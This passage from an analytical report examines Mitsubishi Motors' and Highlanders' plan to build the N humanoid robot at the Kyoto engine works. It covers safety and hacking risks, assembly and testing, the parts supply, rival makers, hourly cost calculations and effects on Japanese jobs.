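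Remote access is a better-documented problem. Japan's AI Safety Institute (2026) cites restaurant robots whose weak login tokens would have let outsiders take control of them, and research showing that hackers could operate the cameras and microphones of robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers (*AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*). An attacker who exploited similar flaws in a humanoid could film inside a factory or make the robot hit someone.

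Fleet learning makes hacking harder to prevent, because the robots have to send out recordings and receive new software. A malicious update could reach every robot as quickly as a legitimate one. Mitsubishi could keep the robots on a separate network, accept only updates with a valid digital signature, and require anyone changing the safety controller to be physically present. Each step would slow the retraining cycle that Highlanders depends on.

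The institute's guide also lists accidents. In South Korea, an industrial robot crushed a man to death after mistaking him for a box. In China, a humanoid suddenly swung its arms and injured a worker. The guide groups the Chinese case with failures of sensors and emergency stops but doesn't establish the cause, so the case is weak evidence about learned controllers. The guide cites another humanoid's fall at its own launch as an example of AI acting unexpectedly in a situation outside its training.

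The South Korean death is the most relevant to the engine line, even though the robot was not a humanoid. The kind of AI mistake that spoils an engine, such as confusing two brackets, can kill when it involves a person. Even if the robot's general vision model recognizes people very well, a scanner that stops the robot for any unexpected object has the advantage of not having to recognize anything.

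ISO and its sister organization IEC are developing specifications for using AI in safety systems. According to the institute, the specifications cover AI that performs a safety function, conventional technology that makes up for the AI's mistakes, and AI that helps engineers design the safety system. A conventional backup is the most practical choice for N, because its AI will keep changing. The institute's guide leaves vision-language-action models, such as the one Highlanders is developing, to later editions.

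### Is safety a Japanese advantage?

At the July announcement, Masuoka said technological capability and "high safety standards" were strengths that would help Japanese manufacturing compete globally, according to The Nation. The government's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026) also lists design that ensures quality and safety among Japan's strengths in robotics.

The claim is plausible for Mitsubishi's factories. A carmaker knows how to find hazards, trace faulty parts and stop a line when something goes wrong, which many young robot companies have never had to do. The claim is less convincing for humanoids. The Japanese economy ministry's April 2026 summary still listed safety certification for AI robots as something Japan had to develop. China had already presented a national system of humanoid standards, with a section on safety and ethics, according to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов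 для человекоподобных роботов*. These standards don't make Chinese robots safe, but they make it harder to argue that Japan is ahead in setting standards.

Nothing published about N shows whether it is safe near people. In its July release, Mitsubishi Motors offered its experience in safety design but gave no stopping time, force limit, fall rate or safety certificate for the robot, and press coverage doesn't mention a certificate either. N may have an unreported certificate, or Highlanders may be working towards one. Until ISO finishes its new standard, a certificate under the existing standards could cover N's arms or its safety circuits, but it would not show that N can lose power next to a person without hurting them.

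## Parts, assembly and the path to 1,000 robots a month

A safety certificate for one N would be of little use if the next thousand robots differed from it, so Mitsubishi Motors would have to build them all alike. It would have to do this at an engine plant in Kyoto, at a rate few humanoid makers have reached.

### The Kyoto site

The Kyoto works is still an engine plant, so Electrek was wrong to call it the "former Kyoto engine plant". At the end of March 2026 it had 1,338 employees, buildings with a book value of 6.9 billion yen, and machinery and vehicles worth 18.7 billion yen, according to Mitsubishi's annual securities report. Newmobility.news may well be right to use the phrase "former engine building", since the plant could have stopped using one building while still making engines in another.

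Accounts of the idle facilities vary. Mitsubishi Motors referred in its July release to "currently unused buildings", Jiji Press reported unused space, and Assembly Magazine, as relayed by humanoid.guide, described an unused engine production line. All three descriptions would fit a line that Mitsubishi shut down, leaving the buildings around it empty. News coverage leaves out which engine the line made, and when and why it stopped.

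One plausible reason is that Mitsubishi now does much of its manufacturing abroad. The machinery and vehicles at its Thai companies have a book value of 70.6 billion yen, compared with 59.3 billion yen at its three Japanese plants combined. Book values depend partly on the age of the equipment, so the comparison is only weak evidence that Kyoto has fewer engines to make than it used to.

Space is unlikely to be a problem. The works has 448,000 square meters of land, although that includes land used by a technical center, and the size of the unused part isn't public. But the buildings will need a lot of new equipment. Much of an engine line consists of machines that bore, mill and polish cast metal. A robot factory could reuse the cranes, compressed air and power supply, and perhaps some machine tools for making housings, but it would need test benches for joints, protection against static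 electricity, calibration rigs, and frames that catch a robot when it falls. TMTPost's report that Mitsubishi will install new production equipment is therefore more realistic than restarting an old line to make a different product.

Mitsubishi's investment plan has no visible entry for robot production. The group planned to invest 140 billion yen in the year to March 2027, up from 85.3 billion the year before, but half of the increase was for Thailand. Planned spending on the parent company's own car-production equipment fell slightly, to 25 billion yen. The "other" category rose from 8.9 billion to 15.1 billion yen and could include a pilot line. The plan dates from March, before the MOU, so Mitsubishi may have added money since.

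### From joint modules to a walking robot

Neither company has described how it would build N, but any electric humanoid goes through roughly the same steps. Production starts with the joints. Workers or machines fit copper coils into a housing, glue magnets to a rotor, and add the reducer, sensors and circuit board. The magnets pull the rotor strongly toward the surrounding metal, so a fixture has to keep it centered as it goes in.

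Each finished joint then runs on a dynamometer, a machine that resists the joint's movement and measures its torque. This test should find stiff gears, excess play and overheating. It also measures small errors in the joint's sensors, so the factory can store corrections in the joint's memory. Catching a fault at this point saves work, because if it turns up in a finished robot's hip, someone has to take the leg off, replace the joint and repeat most of the tests.

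Wiring causes a lot of trouble in machines that bend. If each of N's 31 body joints has two plugs, a robot has 62 connections, not counting those in the hands and cameras. If one connection in 1,000 is bad, the chance that all 62 are good is 0.999⁶², or 94%, so about 60 robots in every 1,000 would have at least one fault. A loose plug can work while the robot stands still and fail when it bends an elbow, so testers have to move every joint through its full range with the power on.

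Workers can build the arms, legs and head separately and join them to the torso, which holds the computers and battery. The robot then needs calibration, because small errors at the joints become larger errors at the hand. If the shoulder is off by a tenth of a degree, a hand 0.6 meters away is off by a millimeter. A calibration rig moves the arm into many poses, measures where the hand really is, and finds the corrections δ that minimize

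Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(qᵢ + δ)‖²

Here qᵢ is the joint angles the robot reports in pose i, f calculates where the hand should be at those angles, and xᵢ is the hand's measured position. Each pose provides three numbers, so an arm with seven joints needs at least three poses. A factory would use dozens to average out measurement noise and correct for limbs that are slightly too long or short.

Calibration matters more for N than for a robot that only repeats its own stored path, because Highlanders wants every robot to benefit from what one has learned. If one robot's hand is 3 millimeters from where its software places it and another's has no such error, a movement that seats a part on the first may jam it on the second. The cameras can correct some of the error, but the training data would be much more useful if the robots matched.

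The first walking tests take place under an overhead frame, with a slack tether that catches the robot if it falls. The robot stands, squats, turns, walks and takes a few shoves while a computer compares its motor currents with those of a robot known to work properly. A leg that draws 15% more current than usual may have a tight gear, even if the robot walks normally.

Burn-in comes last. The robot keeps moving for hours so that parts with hidden defects fail in the factory and not at the customer's. Suppose that 30 robots in every 1,000 have such a defect, and that it takes 10 hours on average to appear, at random. After t hours, the number that the factory still hasn't caught is

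30 × e^(−t/10)

Eight hours of burn-in would leave 13 or 14 defective robots undetected, and 24 hours would leave about three. A 48-hour burn-in would catch nearly all of them but need twice as many test places as 24 hours. At 50 robots a day, a 24-hour burn-in needs at least 50 places if it runs day and night, or 75 if it stops when the second shift ends. Running overnight is the obvious choice, but it requires someone on site in case a battery catches fire.

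### What a carmaker brings

Mitsubishi offered production and quality skills in its release. Highlanders also hopes to draw on the carmaker's purchasing experience, according to Response.jp's June 2026 article *東大発ベンチャー Highlanders がヒューマノイドの量産を本格始動…三菱自動車が出資*. Purchasing is probably the most valuable of these skills at first, because a startup that buys 50 reducers has little influence over the supplier. A carmaker can inspect the supplier's factory, demand records for each batch and arrange a second source before the first one runs short.

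Quality control methods from car manufacturing also transfer well to robots. Car plants track measurements over time and act when the values start to drift, before any part is out of tolerance. If knee-joint friction in newly built robots rises slightly each day for a week, a cutting tool at the gear supplier may be wearing out. The plant could then use serial numbers to identify the robots with affected gears.

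Highlanders can't easily learn durability testing on its own, and the tests take time even for an experienced company. One way to show with 90% confidence that at least 95% of joints last 5,000 hours is to run 45 of them for that long with no failures, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. That takes almost seven months of nonstop running. Even if Highlanders had finished designing the joint by the day of the signing, a test begun that day would end in early February 2027, around the planned start of production.

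Engineers can shorten the test by raising the load. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts a 5,000-hour test to 625 hours, or 26 days. But a heavily loaded joint may fail in ways it never would in normal use, for example because the grease overheats. The shorter test is good for finding weak bearings but much less reliable for seals, cables and glue.

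Other carmaking practices, such as testing each product against fixed limits, suit robots poorly. A car factory can check brakes and headlights this way in a few minutes, but N's walking depends on a neural network that Highlanders intends to keep changing, so a robot that passes with one version of the software may stumble with the next. Mitsubishi would need one fixed version of the software for testing hardware in the factory, and Highlanders would have to test each update separately on robots from different production batches.

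Carmakers also expect a design to stay fixed. N is Highlanders' fourth generation of humanoid in a little over three years, a sensible pace for a startup but a difficult one for a production line. If a machine tool needs 30 minutes to cut each joint housing from a block of metal, making 30,000 a month takes 15,000 machine hours, or 47 machines running two shifts. If a die-casting machine makes one a minute, two machines are enough, with some finishing afterwards, but the molds take months to make and fit only one design. Highlanders would have to choose between freezing N early and paying for a much larger machine shop.

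The companies haven't disclosed who would do what, and humanoid.guide noted the same about the division of work with suppliers. Highlanders has about 35 people at most, by Yokoyama's figures, so it could hardly buy parts for 1,000 robots a month while also developing the AI. Most likely, Highlanders would provide the design and software, and Mitsubishi would handle purchasing, assembly and quality.

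It is also unclear whether the Kyoto plant would make the joints or buy them finished. This choice would change the project more than any other. Final assembly could start with benches, hoists and test frames, whereas making joints requires mastering several precision processes at once. If the early 2027 start is realistic, the plant will probably begin with finished joints from suppliers or from Highlanders' existing workshop.

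The contract would also need a rule for deciding which company is responsible when a robot fails. If a new robot falls during its walking test, the cause might be a misaligned ankle, which would be Mitsubishi's fault, or the control network, which would be Highlanders'. The motor and sensor recordings could often identify the cause if both companies can see them.

### One robot every 19 minutes

With 20 working days a month and two eight-hour shifts a day, a factory has 320 hours, or 19,200 minutes. To make 1,000 robots in that time, it has to finish one every

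19,200 / 1,000 = 19.2 minutes

This is the takt time, and it has to include breaks and stoppages. A single shift would reduce it to 9.6 minutes. At the much lower rate that Response.jp reported in July, 1,000 robots a year, the two-shift line would have almost four hours for each robot. A well-organized workshop could manage that, but building one every 19 minutes would require a production line.

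Actuators for the joints have to be made faster than the robots themselves. At an assumed 30 joints per robot, the factory or its suppliers would have to make 30,000 actuators a month, or one every 38 seconds. With only the 19 joints reported for HL Human, they would have to make one a minute. These figures exclude the fingers. Two hands like Honda's, with 16 driven joints each, would add 32,000 smaller actuators a month and shorten the interval to about 19 seconds.

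Assembly would not require a huge workforce. If final assembly takes ten hours of work per robot and one robot is finished every 19.2 minutes, 31 people have to be working at any moment (600 ÷ 19.2). If each of 30 joints takes another 20 minutes of work, that adds 31 people. Two shifts would need about 125 people, less than a tenth of the Kyoto works' present staff, plus those who test, repair and move parts. If each joint needs ten minutes on a dynamometer, 16 dynamometers running all the time can keep up.

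Failed tests are harder to absorb because each failed robot must be repaired and retested, taking a place on the test frame that a new robot could have used. Suppose the frames can handle 1,000 tests a month and every robot, new or repaired, passes with probability y. The factory then gets 1,000 × y good robots a month, however fast the assembly line runs. If each robot has 30 joints that each work with probability p, and no other faults, y is p³⁰.

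| Chance that a joint is good | Robots that pass each time | Good robots a month | If stoppages also take 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 740 | 666 |
| 99.5% | 86% | 860 | 774 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 970 | 873 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 997 | 897 |

If 99 out of 100 joints from a supplier were good, a quarter of the robots would still fail. The earlier test of each joint is therefore very important. If the dynamometer catches nine out of ten bad joints, the share of good joints going into the robots rises from 99% to about 99.9%. Extra test frames would also help, but they wouldn't reduce the repair work. If 86% of robot tests ended in a pass, the factory would need capacity for 1,163 tests a month to deliver 1,000 robots, and would have 163 repairs to do.

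Missing parts can also stop a line. If 40 critical parts each arrive on time in 99% of weeks, all 40 arrive on time in only about 67% of weeks. Car plants keep stock of the parts most likely to arrive late and press suppliers for early warning, but nobody knows yet which parts those are for a new robot.

Increasing production to 1,000 robots a month may be the most difficult part of the plan. Masuoka expects the first mass-produced robots to ship around April 2027, and humanoid.guide, citing Kyodo, gives the end of that year as the deadline for reaching 1,000 a month. If the Kyoto plant made ten robots in April and increased output by the same percentage every month, it would need 78% monthly growth to make 1,000 in December. It would have built about 2,270 by the end of December, nearly half of them in that month.

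Growth that fast leaves little time to learn from mistakes. If a part wore out after three months of work, the 116 robots built by the end of July would all have shown the fault by the end of October, but by then the Kyoto plant would have built another 594 with the same part. A slower increase in production would be cheaper if the design has a serious flaw, as a first mass-produced humanoid very likely does.

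### Parts from Japan

Highlanders is trying to source motors, reducers, batteries, sensors, control boards and even the assembly lines within Japan, Response.jp reported in June. It wants to depend less on foreign parts and to be able to develop, make and maintain the robots domestically. A nearby supplier can fix a bad batch in days, and domestic sourcing would make Highlanders less exposed to a trade dispute. But Chinese suppliers already make humanoid parts in large numbers, so avoiding them probably means giving up some of the cheapest and most easily available joints.

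Press reports mention "domestically sourced parts" without giving the Japanese share or naming suppliers. The term can be misleading, because a motor from a factory in Japan may contain magnets from China. Masuoka's remark that only the Nvidia chips are foreign was about technology, so some magnets, bearings or battery cells could still be imported.

Japan has companies that could supply parts for a humanoid. In July 2025, Waseda University, the robot maker tmsuk, the electronics company Murata Manufacturing and others formed the Kyoto Humanoid Association, according to eWeek's *Japan Eyes Plan to Mass Produce Humanoid Robots By 2027*. The chipmaker Renesas and Sumitomo Heavy Industries joined later and contribute sensors, motors and control chips. The group planned a prototype by March 2026 and mass production in 2027. It is designing a human-sized robot for research and a 2.5-meter robot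 for disasters that is meant to lift more than 50 kilograms.

Highlanders isn't among the members that eWeek names. Two Japanese humanoid projects could give suppliers a reason to invest in new machines, since each supplier would have more than one possible customer. If both projects went into production in 2027, they might also compete for the same limited supply.

Precision reducers are the most likely mechanical bottleneck. Many robot arms use strain wave gears, in which an oval cam presses a thin, flexible steel cup against a toothed ring. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring has 102, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, a 50-to-1 reduction. These gears are very compact and have almost no play. But the cup flexes twice with every turn of the motor, so the steel must be free of flaws and the teeth accurate to a few thousandths of a millimeter.

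At full rate, Kyoto would use 360,000 reducers a year in the body joints alone. That is enough for 60,000 typical factory arms, which have six joints each. Japan installed about 44,500 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Japanese companies build many more for export, and some of the leading reducer makers are based in Japan, but Kyoto would still be a large new customer. Suppliers would probably want firm orders, which an MOU doesn't provide, before buying grinding machines to meet this demand.

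Highlanders could reduce the problem by using ordinary planetary gears in the legs, where a lower gear ratio also softens impacts. They are easier to mass-produce, and more companies make them. The shoulders, elbows and wrists would still benefit from more precise gears. N's mix of gears is not public.

Spare parts add to the demand for joints. A working fleet of 12,000 robots has 360,000 joints. If 5% of them need replacement each year, suppliers have to make another 18,000, or 1,500 a month. That is small compared with new production, but the demand for replacements would continue even if robot production in Kyoto stopped.

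Strong, compact motors use magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep their strength when hot. Politics matters more than volume in securing these magnets, because China makes most of the world's supply. At an assumed 50 grams per joint, each N would contain 1.5 kilograms of magnets and Kyoto would need 18 tonnes a year, about as much as 12,000 electric cars with 1.5 kilograms each. Mitsubishi has long bought motors with such magnets for its hybrid and electric cars.

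In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Suzuki paused production of its Swift in Japan in May and June because of a parts shortage that press reports attributed to the new controls. Elon Musk said the controls had also affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use.

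That condition could cause problems for Highlanders, which has tested its robots in defense. In January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. A magnet supplier might have to show that its magnets will end up in an engine factory, which would be harder to prove if Highlanders sold the same kind of robot to the military. Highlanders could keep separate parts and records for its defense work, though this would add paperwork.

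Magnets can be made without heavy rare earths. Honda and the steelmaker Daido developed one for hybrid-car motors in 2016. Such magnets usually tolerate less heat, and a robot's joints get hot when it holds something still, so N might need larger motors, better cooling or more idle time. Stockpiling a few months' supply of magnets would be simpler. At 1,000 robots a month, three months' supply would weigh 4.5 tonnes and fit in a small storeroom, but Mitsubishi or its motor supplier would have to buy the magnets while they were available.

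Batteries are a smaller worry. A thousand two-hour packs hold about 1.4 to 1.8 megawatt-hours in total, roughly as much as 23 to 30 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. Even three packs per robot would be a minor order for a cell maker, so the main difficulty could be getting one to take on such a small customer. A carmaker's existing contracts should help with that.

### What other makers have built

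Announced capacity is easy to confuse with production, especially when companies use the same round numbers for both. The Chinese company AgiBot provides the strongest evidence that a young company can make humanoids at the rate planned for Kyoto. According to newmobility.news, AgiBot said it produced its 15,000th "embodied-AI" robot in June 2026. That total includes wheeled robots such as the A2-W as well as two-legged ones.

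AgiBot, like Highlanders, was founded in 2023. It announced its 1,000th robot in January 2025 and its 5,000th that December, an average of about 360 a month. The next 10,000 took about six months, or roughly 1,700 a month. AgiBot therefore seems to have passed 1,000 a month around the start of 2026, roughly a year after its 1,000th robot. Production in Kyoto would have to reach that rate within about nine months of the first shipment.

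| Company | Figure | Status | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 4,000 robots from January to December 2025 | Built | About 360 |
| AgiBot | 10,000 robots from December 2025 to June 2026 | Built | About 1,700 |
| Unitree | More than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 | Shipped | About 460 |
| Figure | 12,000 a year, announced in March 2025 | Capacity | 1,000 |
| Tesla | About 10,000 in 2025 | Goal, missed | About 830 |
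| Boston Dynamics | 30,000 a year by 2028 | Planned capacity | 2,500 |
| Mitsubishi Motors and Highlanders | 1,000 a month by the end of 2027 | Reported goal | 1,000 |

Unitree's total is self-reported and excludes its wheeled robots. Many of the humanoids in it are smaller than N and go to laboratories, schools and performers, which can tolerate more faults than an engine line can. Unitree had also made four-legged robots for years, so it already had working joints and suppliers when it started making humanoids. Highlanders also has four-legged robots, but far fewer of them.

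Figure's announced plan is the closest match to the Kyoto plan. Its first production line was to have a capacity of 12,000 humanoids a year, or 1,000 a month. The company said it would make many of the critical parts itself, including actuators, because no mature supply chain existed. Making its own parts gives Figure more control over the design, but it also means running more factories.

Boston Dynamics has a longer schedule for Atlas than Mitsubishi has for N. It has launched the production version, and newmobility.news reported that the first robots would go to Hyundai and Google DeepMind in 2026. But Hyundai won't start phasing them in at its Georgia car plant until 2028, according to Axios. Boston Dynamics has worked on legged robots for decades and is owned by a carmaker, so inexperience doesn't explain the two years between the first deliveries and regular factory use. That seems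 a reasonable allowance for a machine this complicated.

Tesla is a less encouraging precedent. In January 2025, Musk said the company's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though he expected it to make only several thousand. A year later he said Optimus was still in research and development. He also announced that Tesla would stop making two car models in California and use the space for robots, with a long-term goal of a million a year. Musk has said production will increase slowly because almost nothing in Optimus comes from an existing supply chain.

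Tesla had money, motor engineers and car factories, and still missed its first target by a wide margin. Mitsubishi is starting later, when better parts are available, and has a simpler goal, but it prefers Japanese suppliers and its partner has a few dozen people. The Kyoto plant could plausibly have enough floor space and equipment for 1,000 robots a month by the end of 2027. Completing 1,000 good robots in a month will probably take at least a year longer, and even a few hundred a month by December 2027 would be fast.

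## Costs, customers and Japanese competitors

At 1,000 robots a month, the Kyoto plant would make 12,000 a year, far more than Mitsubishi Motors could use. The company's three Japanese plants had 7,938 employees at the end of March 2026, according to its annual securities report. A robot that works two eight-hour shifts at half human speed does one person's daily work, so a year's output could replace all of those employees and leave about 4,000 robots unused.

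If robots took over a tenth of the plants' work, Mitsubishi would need about 800 of them, which the Kyoto line could build in less than a month. If each robot lasted five years, the company would then buy about 160 replacements a year, just over 1% of the line's capacity. Nearly all the robots built at full capacity would have to go to other customers.

Robots would be a small business for Mitsubishi even with a full order book. At an assumed price of 10 million yen each, 12,000 robots would bring in 120 billion yen a year, about 4% of the company's present sales. Its May 2026 strategy calls for about 1 trillion yen of growth investment over four years and 13 new vehicles by fiscal 2031. The summary in its securities report doesn't mention robots, but it calls for a review of production capacity and fixed costs, which may explain some of the interest in finding a use for empty buildings.

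### Who else might buy them

Nobody has publicly ordered N. In August, newmobility.news pointed out that 1,000 a month was a capacity target, not a count of orders, and that there was no price. Later coverage mentions neither an order nor a price.

Highlanders' tests in defense, infrastructure, logistics and telecommunications are weak evidence of demand for N. Response.jp reported in June that the tests covered rough ground, heavy loads, inspection rounds and remote operation, but it named no customers and didn't distinguish tests of humanoids from tests of four-legged robots. Most of those jobs suit four-legged robots at least as well as humanoids.

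Highlanders has named only one partner for work outside car-making, the bridge builder Kawada Industries, and it wants the four-legged robot. On November 10, 2026, the two companies announced a system in which the HLQ EDGE carries a camera around a building site while Kawada's AI checks for hazards, counts materials and tracks progress. They will test it on a full-size model of a bridge and start using it on real sites in fiscal 2027, according to Mynavi News' *川田工業とHighlanders、4足歩行ロボ×AIで建設現場を可視化* (2026). The companies are developing the system jointly, and no order size has been reported. Kawada is an unlikely buyer for N because its parent company is developing its own humanoid.

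In defense, a competitor has already won the best-publicized contract. Japan's army wants robots to patrol its bases around the clock, and in June a group of GMO Internet companies and the startup Mirai Robot announced that it had won the trial (Response.jp, *AI搭載四足歩行ロボットで自衛隊駐屯地警備を自律化へ GMOインターネットと未来ロボット*, 2026). Its robots also have four legs. The army has about 160 bases, so even ten robots at each would total 1,600, less than two months of Kyoto's planned output. Competition is also growing in infrastructure inspection. In July, the Japanese company Atraclab presented a four-legged robot for inspection and disaster work, with wheels at the ends of its legs so that it can roll on flat ground and step over obstacles (Response.jp, *四脚の先足に車輪、フィールドロボット『AT-FOX』…災害対応やインフラ点検など多用途*, 2026).

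Factories and warehouses are a better fit for N, and they are the markets Masuoka named in October. Nissan, Mitsubishi's largest shareholder with 27% of the votes, is more likely to influence the plan financially than as a customer. It announced 20,000 job cuts worldwide and plant closures in 2025, so finding enough workers is unlikely to be its main problem. Under a 2016 agreement, Mitsubishi needs Nissan's consent for strategic partnerships and for investments above a set amount. It isn't public whether the Kyoto line would be large enough to require consent.

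No price is available for N, but other robots provide a rough guide. The London company Humanoid has more than 34,000 preorders for a wheeled factory robot, worth about $2.4 billion, according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid claims 34,000 preorders for wheeled HMND 01*. That is about $70,000 each, or 10.6 million yen at 150 yen to the dollar. The preorders aren't binding, and if one in ten became a purchase, a company would need 120,000 of them to fill a year of production in Kyoto. In Japan, a four-legged robot based on a University of Tokyo design had a target price of several million yen, DRONE.jp reported. Four-legged robots usually have 12 driven joints, while N has 31 as well as fingers, so 10 million yen would be a fairly low price for a Japanese humanoid.

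### What an hour of work costs

For a job that a person could also do, the purchase price matters less than the cost of getting the work done. A rough formula is

C = (P/H + m + s) / v

Here C is the cost of having the robot do the work a person does in an hour, P is the robot's price, H is the hours it works before it wears out, m is its maintenance cost per hour, s is the hourly cost of the people who look after it, and v is its speed as a fraction of a person's.

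Suppose that N costs 10 million yen and works 20,000 hours, which is two shifts a day, 250 days a year, for five years. Maintenance costs 250 yen an hour, or half the purchase price over the robot's life. One person, who costs the employer 3,000 yen an hour, looks after five robots, so each robot's share is 600 yen. If N works at half human speed,

C = (500 + 250 + 600) / 0.5 = 2,700 yen

None of these inputs comes from Highlanders. Electricity adds little to the cost, since a robot that draws less than a kilowatt uses about 20 yen's worth an hour.

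Japanese manufacturers paid their employees roughly 400,000 yen a month in 2024, including overtime and bonuses, for about 155 hours of work, according to the labor ministry's monthly survey. That comes to about 2,600 yen an hour, or 3,000 with the employer's social insurance contributions. Permanent staff at a carmaker probably cost more, and temporary workers less. Kyoto's minimum wage was 1,122 yen an hour in fiscal 2025.

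On these assumptions, N would be 300 yen an hour cheaper than a person. It does the equivalent of 2,000 human hours a year, so it would save 600,000 yen a year, or 3 million yen over its life. Spending 3 million yen on preparing the workstation would use up the whole saving. The saving would also disappear if N spoiled one engine worth 200,000 yen every 1,000 hours it worked, or about every three months, because that would add 400 yen to the cost of each human-equivalent hour.

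The table below changes one assumption at a time. The results are in yen per human-equivalent hour, compared with 2,700 in the original calculation.

| Assumption | Starting value | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50% of a person's | 5,400 | 1,350 |
| Supervision | 600 yen an hour | 2,100 | 3,900 |
| Price | 10 million yen | 2,200 | 3,700 |
| Working life | 20,000 hours | 3,700 | 2,200 |
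| Maintenance | 250 yen an hour | 2,450 | 3,200 |

Speed affects the calculation most. N would lose its entire advantage over a 3,000-yen worker if it worked at 45% of human speed instead of 50%. Speed is also the least certain number, because carmakers publish almost no comparisons of humanoids with people.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of speed, because a robot that works twice as fast also makes twice as many mistakes an hour unless its success rate improves. If supervision doubled too, the cost would fall to 1,950 yen rather than 1,350. A robot that rarely needs help may be worth more to Highlanders than a fast one.

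A lower price would help only to a limited extent, because N's work would still cost 1,700 yen an hour even if Highlanders gave the robot away. The Chinese company EngineAI is selling its T800, a humanoid about as tall as N, as stronger than most workers at about a third of the cost (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’* (2025)). N's hourly cost is a good reason to be skeptical of the cost claim. To reach a third of 3,000 yen, or 1,000 yen an hour, a robot with the supervision and maintenance costs assumed here would have to match human speed and cost no more than 3 million yen. At half that speed, its work would cost more than 1,000 yen an hour even if the robot were free.

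The robot's hourly cost also depends on how many shifts a factory runs. A factory that runs only one, as many small Japanese manufacturers do, would get 10,000 hours out of the robot in five years. If the robot was worn out or obsolete by then, its cost would rise to 3,700 yen an hour. N would therefore pay off soonest in large plants that run two shifts, which are also the plants that can best afford conventional automation. Leasing could make N less risky for small companies, but Highlanders or a finance company would then lose money if the robots wore out early.

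### How fast the robots could get cheaper

In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Engineers have since found similar learning curves for many products. Workers get faster, engineers remove steps, fewer units fail their tests and suppliers invest in better tools. If cost falls by 15% with each doubling, the cost of the nth robot compared with the 100th is

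c(n) = c(100) × (n/100)^log₂(0.85)

Going from 100 to 12,000 robots takes about 6.9 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost per robot by 15%, the 12,000th robot would cost about a third as much as the 100th (0.85^6.9 ≈ 0.33). If the 100th cost 20 million yen to build, the 12,000th would cost about 6.5 million.

How far the cost per robot would fall depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody knows for N. If the cost falls 10% each time total production doubles, the 12,000th robot would cost almost half as much as the 100th. If it falls 20%, the 12,000th would cost about a fifth as much. The cost would also fall more slowly over time, because each doubling takes longer. At the full production rate, going from 12,000 robots to 24,000 would take a year, and the next doubling would take two.

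Many of a robot's parts don't get cheaper as the factory gains experience. Nvidia sells its chips to thousands of customers, and its prices don't depend on how efficiently the Kyoto factory assembles robots. Magnet prices depend on China. If the 100th robot cost 20 million yen, including 8 million for parts that never got cheaper, the 12,000th would still cost about 12 million, or 60% as much. A new model could also reverse some of the savings, and Highlanders has been releasing more than one new humanoid a year.

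The argument is also circular, because the robots become cheap only if Kyoto builds thousands, and customers may not order that many until the price falls. Mitsubishi could sell the first robots at a loss, but it would be betting on a learning rate that it can measure only after building several hundred. The bet looks worse because Chinese competitors have already built thousands more robots and are further along their own learning curves.

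Even if the learning curve worked perfectly and N's price fell by two-thirds, from 10 million yen to 3.3 million, the cost of a human-equivalent hour would fall only from 2,700 yen to about 2,030, because supervision and maintenance costs would stay the same. Manufacturing in Kyoto can make the robot cheaper, but the number of people needed to supervise it depends on the AI.

### Empty jobs or lost jobs

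Masuoka justifies the robots by citing Japan's falling population, which isn't quite the same as a shortage of factory workers. Japanese manufacturing employed about 12 million people in 2002 and about 10.5 million in 2024, according to the government's Labor Force Survey. The number of workers under 35 fell from 3.8 million to about 2.6 million. Some of those jobs went abroad or to machines, so the decline overstates how many positions manufacturers could not fill.

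Immigration policy gives a better idea of the gap. In March 2024, the government used its forecast of the labor shortage to set a five-year limit of 173,300 foreign workers for makers of industrial products under its Specified Skilled Worker visa, or almost 35,000 a year. If each robot did one person's work, Kyoto's full output could cover about a third of that annual figure. The robots would matter nationally, but they wouldn't come close to replacing immigration or higher pay as ways to address the shortage.

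The argument that robots fill empty jobs is strongest where a company has advertised for months without success. A robot may then keep a production line open and protect the jobs of the other workers on it. Research on Japan supports a version of this argument. Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito studied industrial robots from 1978 to 2017 and found that a 1% fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by about 1.5% and employment by about 0.4%. Cheaper production probably let manufacturers sell more, so they hired more people for the work robots didn't do.

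Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found the opposite in the United States. Between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. The Japanese study's setting is closer to Kyoto, but much of it covers years when Japanese industry was expanding and selling more abroad. Both studies cover machines that did a few tasks, such as welding. If a humanoid eventually learns most of the tasks on a line, fewer new jobs will remain for the people it replaces, an effect neither study can measure.

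Robots could replace workers at Mitsubishi without the company reporting any layoffs. Japanese law makes it difficult to dismiss permanent employees, but a company can let a temporary worker's contract run out. The parent company's permanent staff fell from 13,844 in March 2024 to 13,498 two years later, while its average number of temporary workers rose from 3,637 to 3,865. If the robots work well, temporary workers would probably be the first to lose their jobs.

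Robots can hold down wages even if no one loses a job. Japanese unions won average raises of more than 5% in 2024 and 2025, the largest in over 30 years, partly because employers struggled to find staff. If a robot does an hour's work for 2,700 yen, an employer has less reason to pay a person much more than that for the same task. But a worker who supervises five robots has more responsibility than one who places parts, and could reasonably ask for higher pay.

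Coverage of the Kyoto plan doesn't include a response from Mitsubishi's union. In South Korea, Hyundai's union responded to that company's humanoid plan in January 2026 by saying that not one robot could enter a workplace without a labor-management agreement. Japanese car unions have usually been more willing to accept automation in return for job security. In 1983, Nissan and its union signed an agreement that the company would consult the union on new technology and not lay off workers because of it. A similar agreement would suit Kyoto well, provided it covered temporary workers.

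### Japan's other humanoid projects

Highlanders has the most ambitious schedule of the main Japanese humanoid projects, though the Kyoto Humanoid Association has also aimed for mass production in 2027.

| Project | Plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Motors and Highlanders | Start of production, then 1,000 robots a month | Early 2027, then end of 2027 |
| Kyoto Humanoid Association | Mass production | 2027 |
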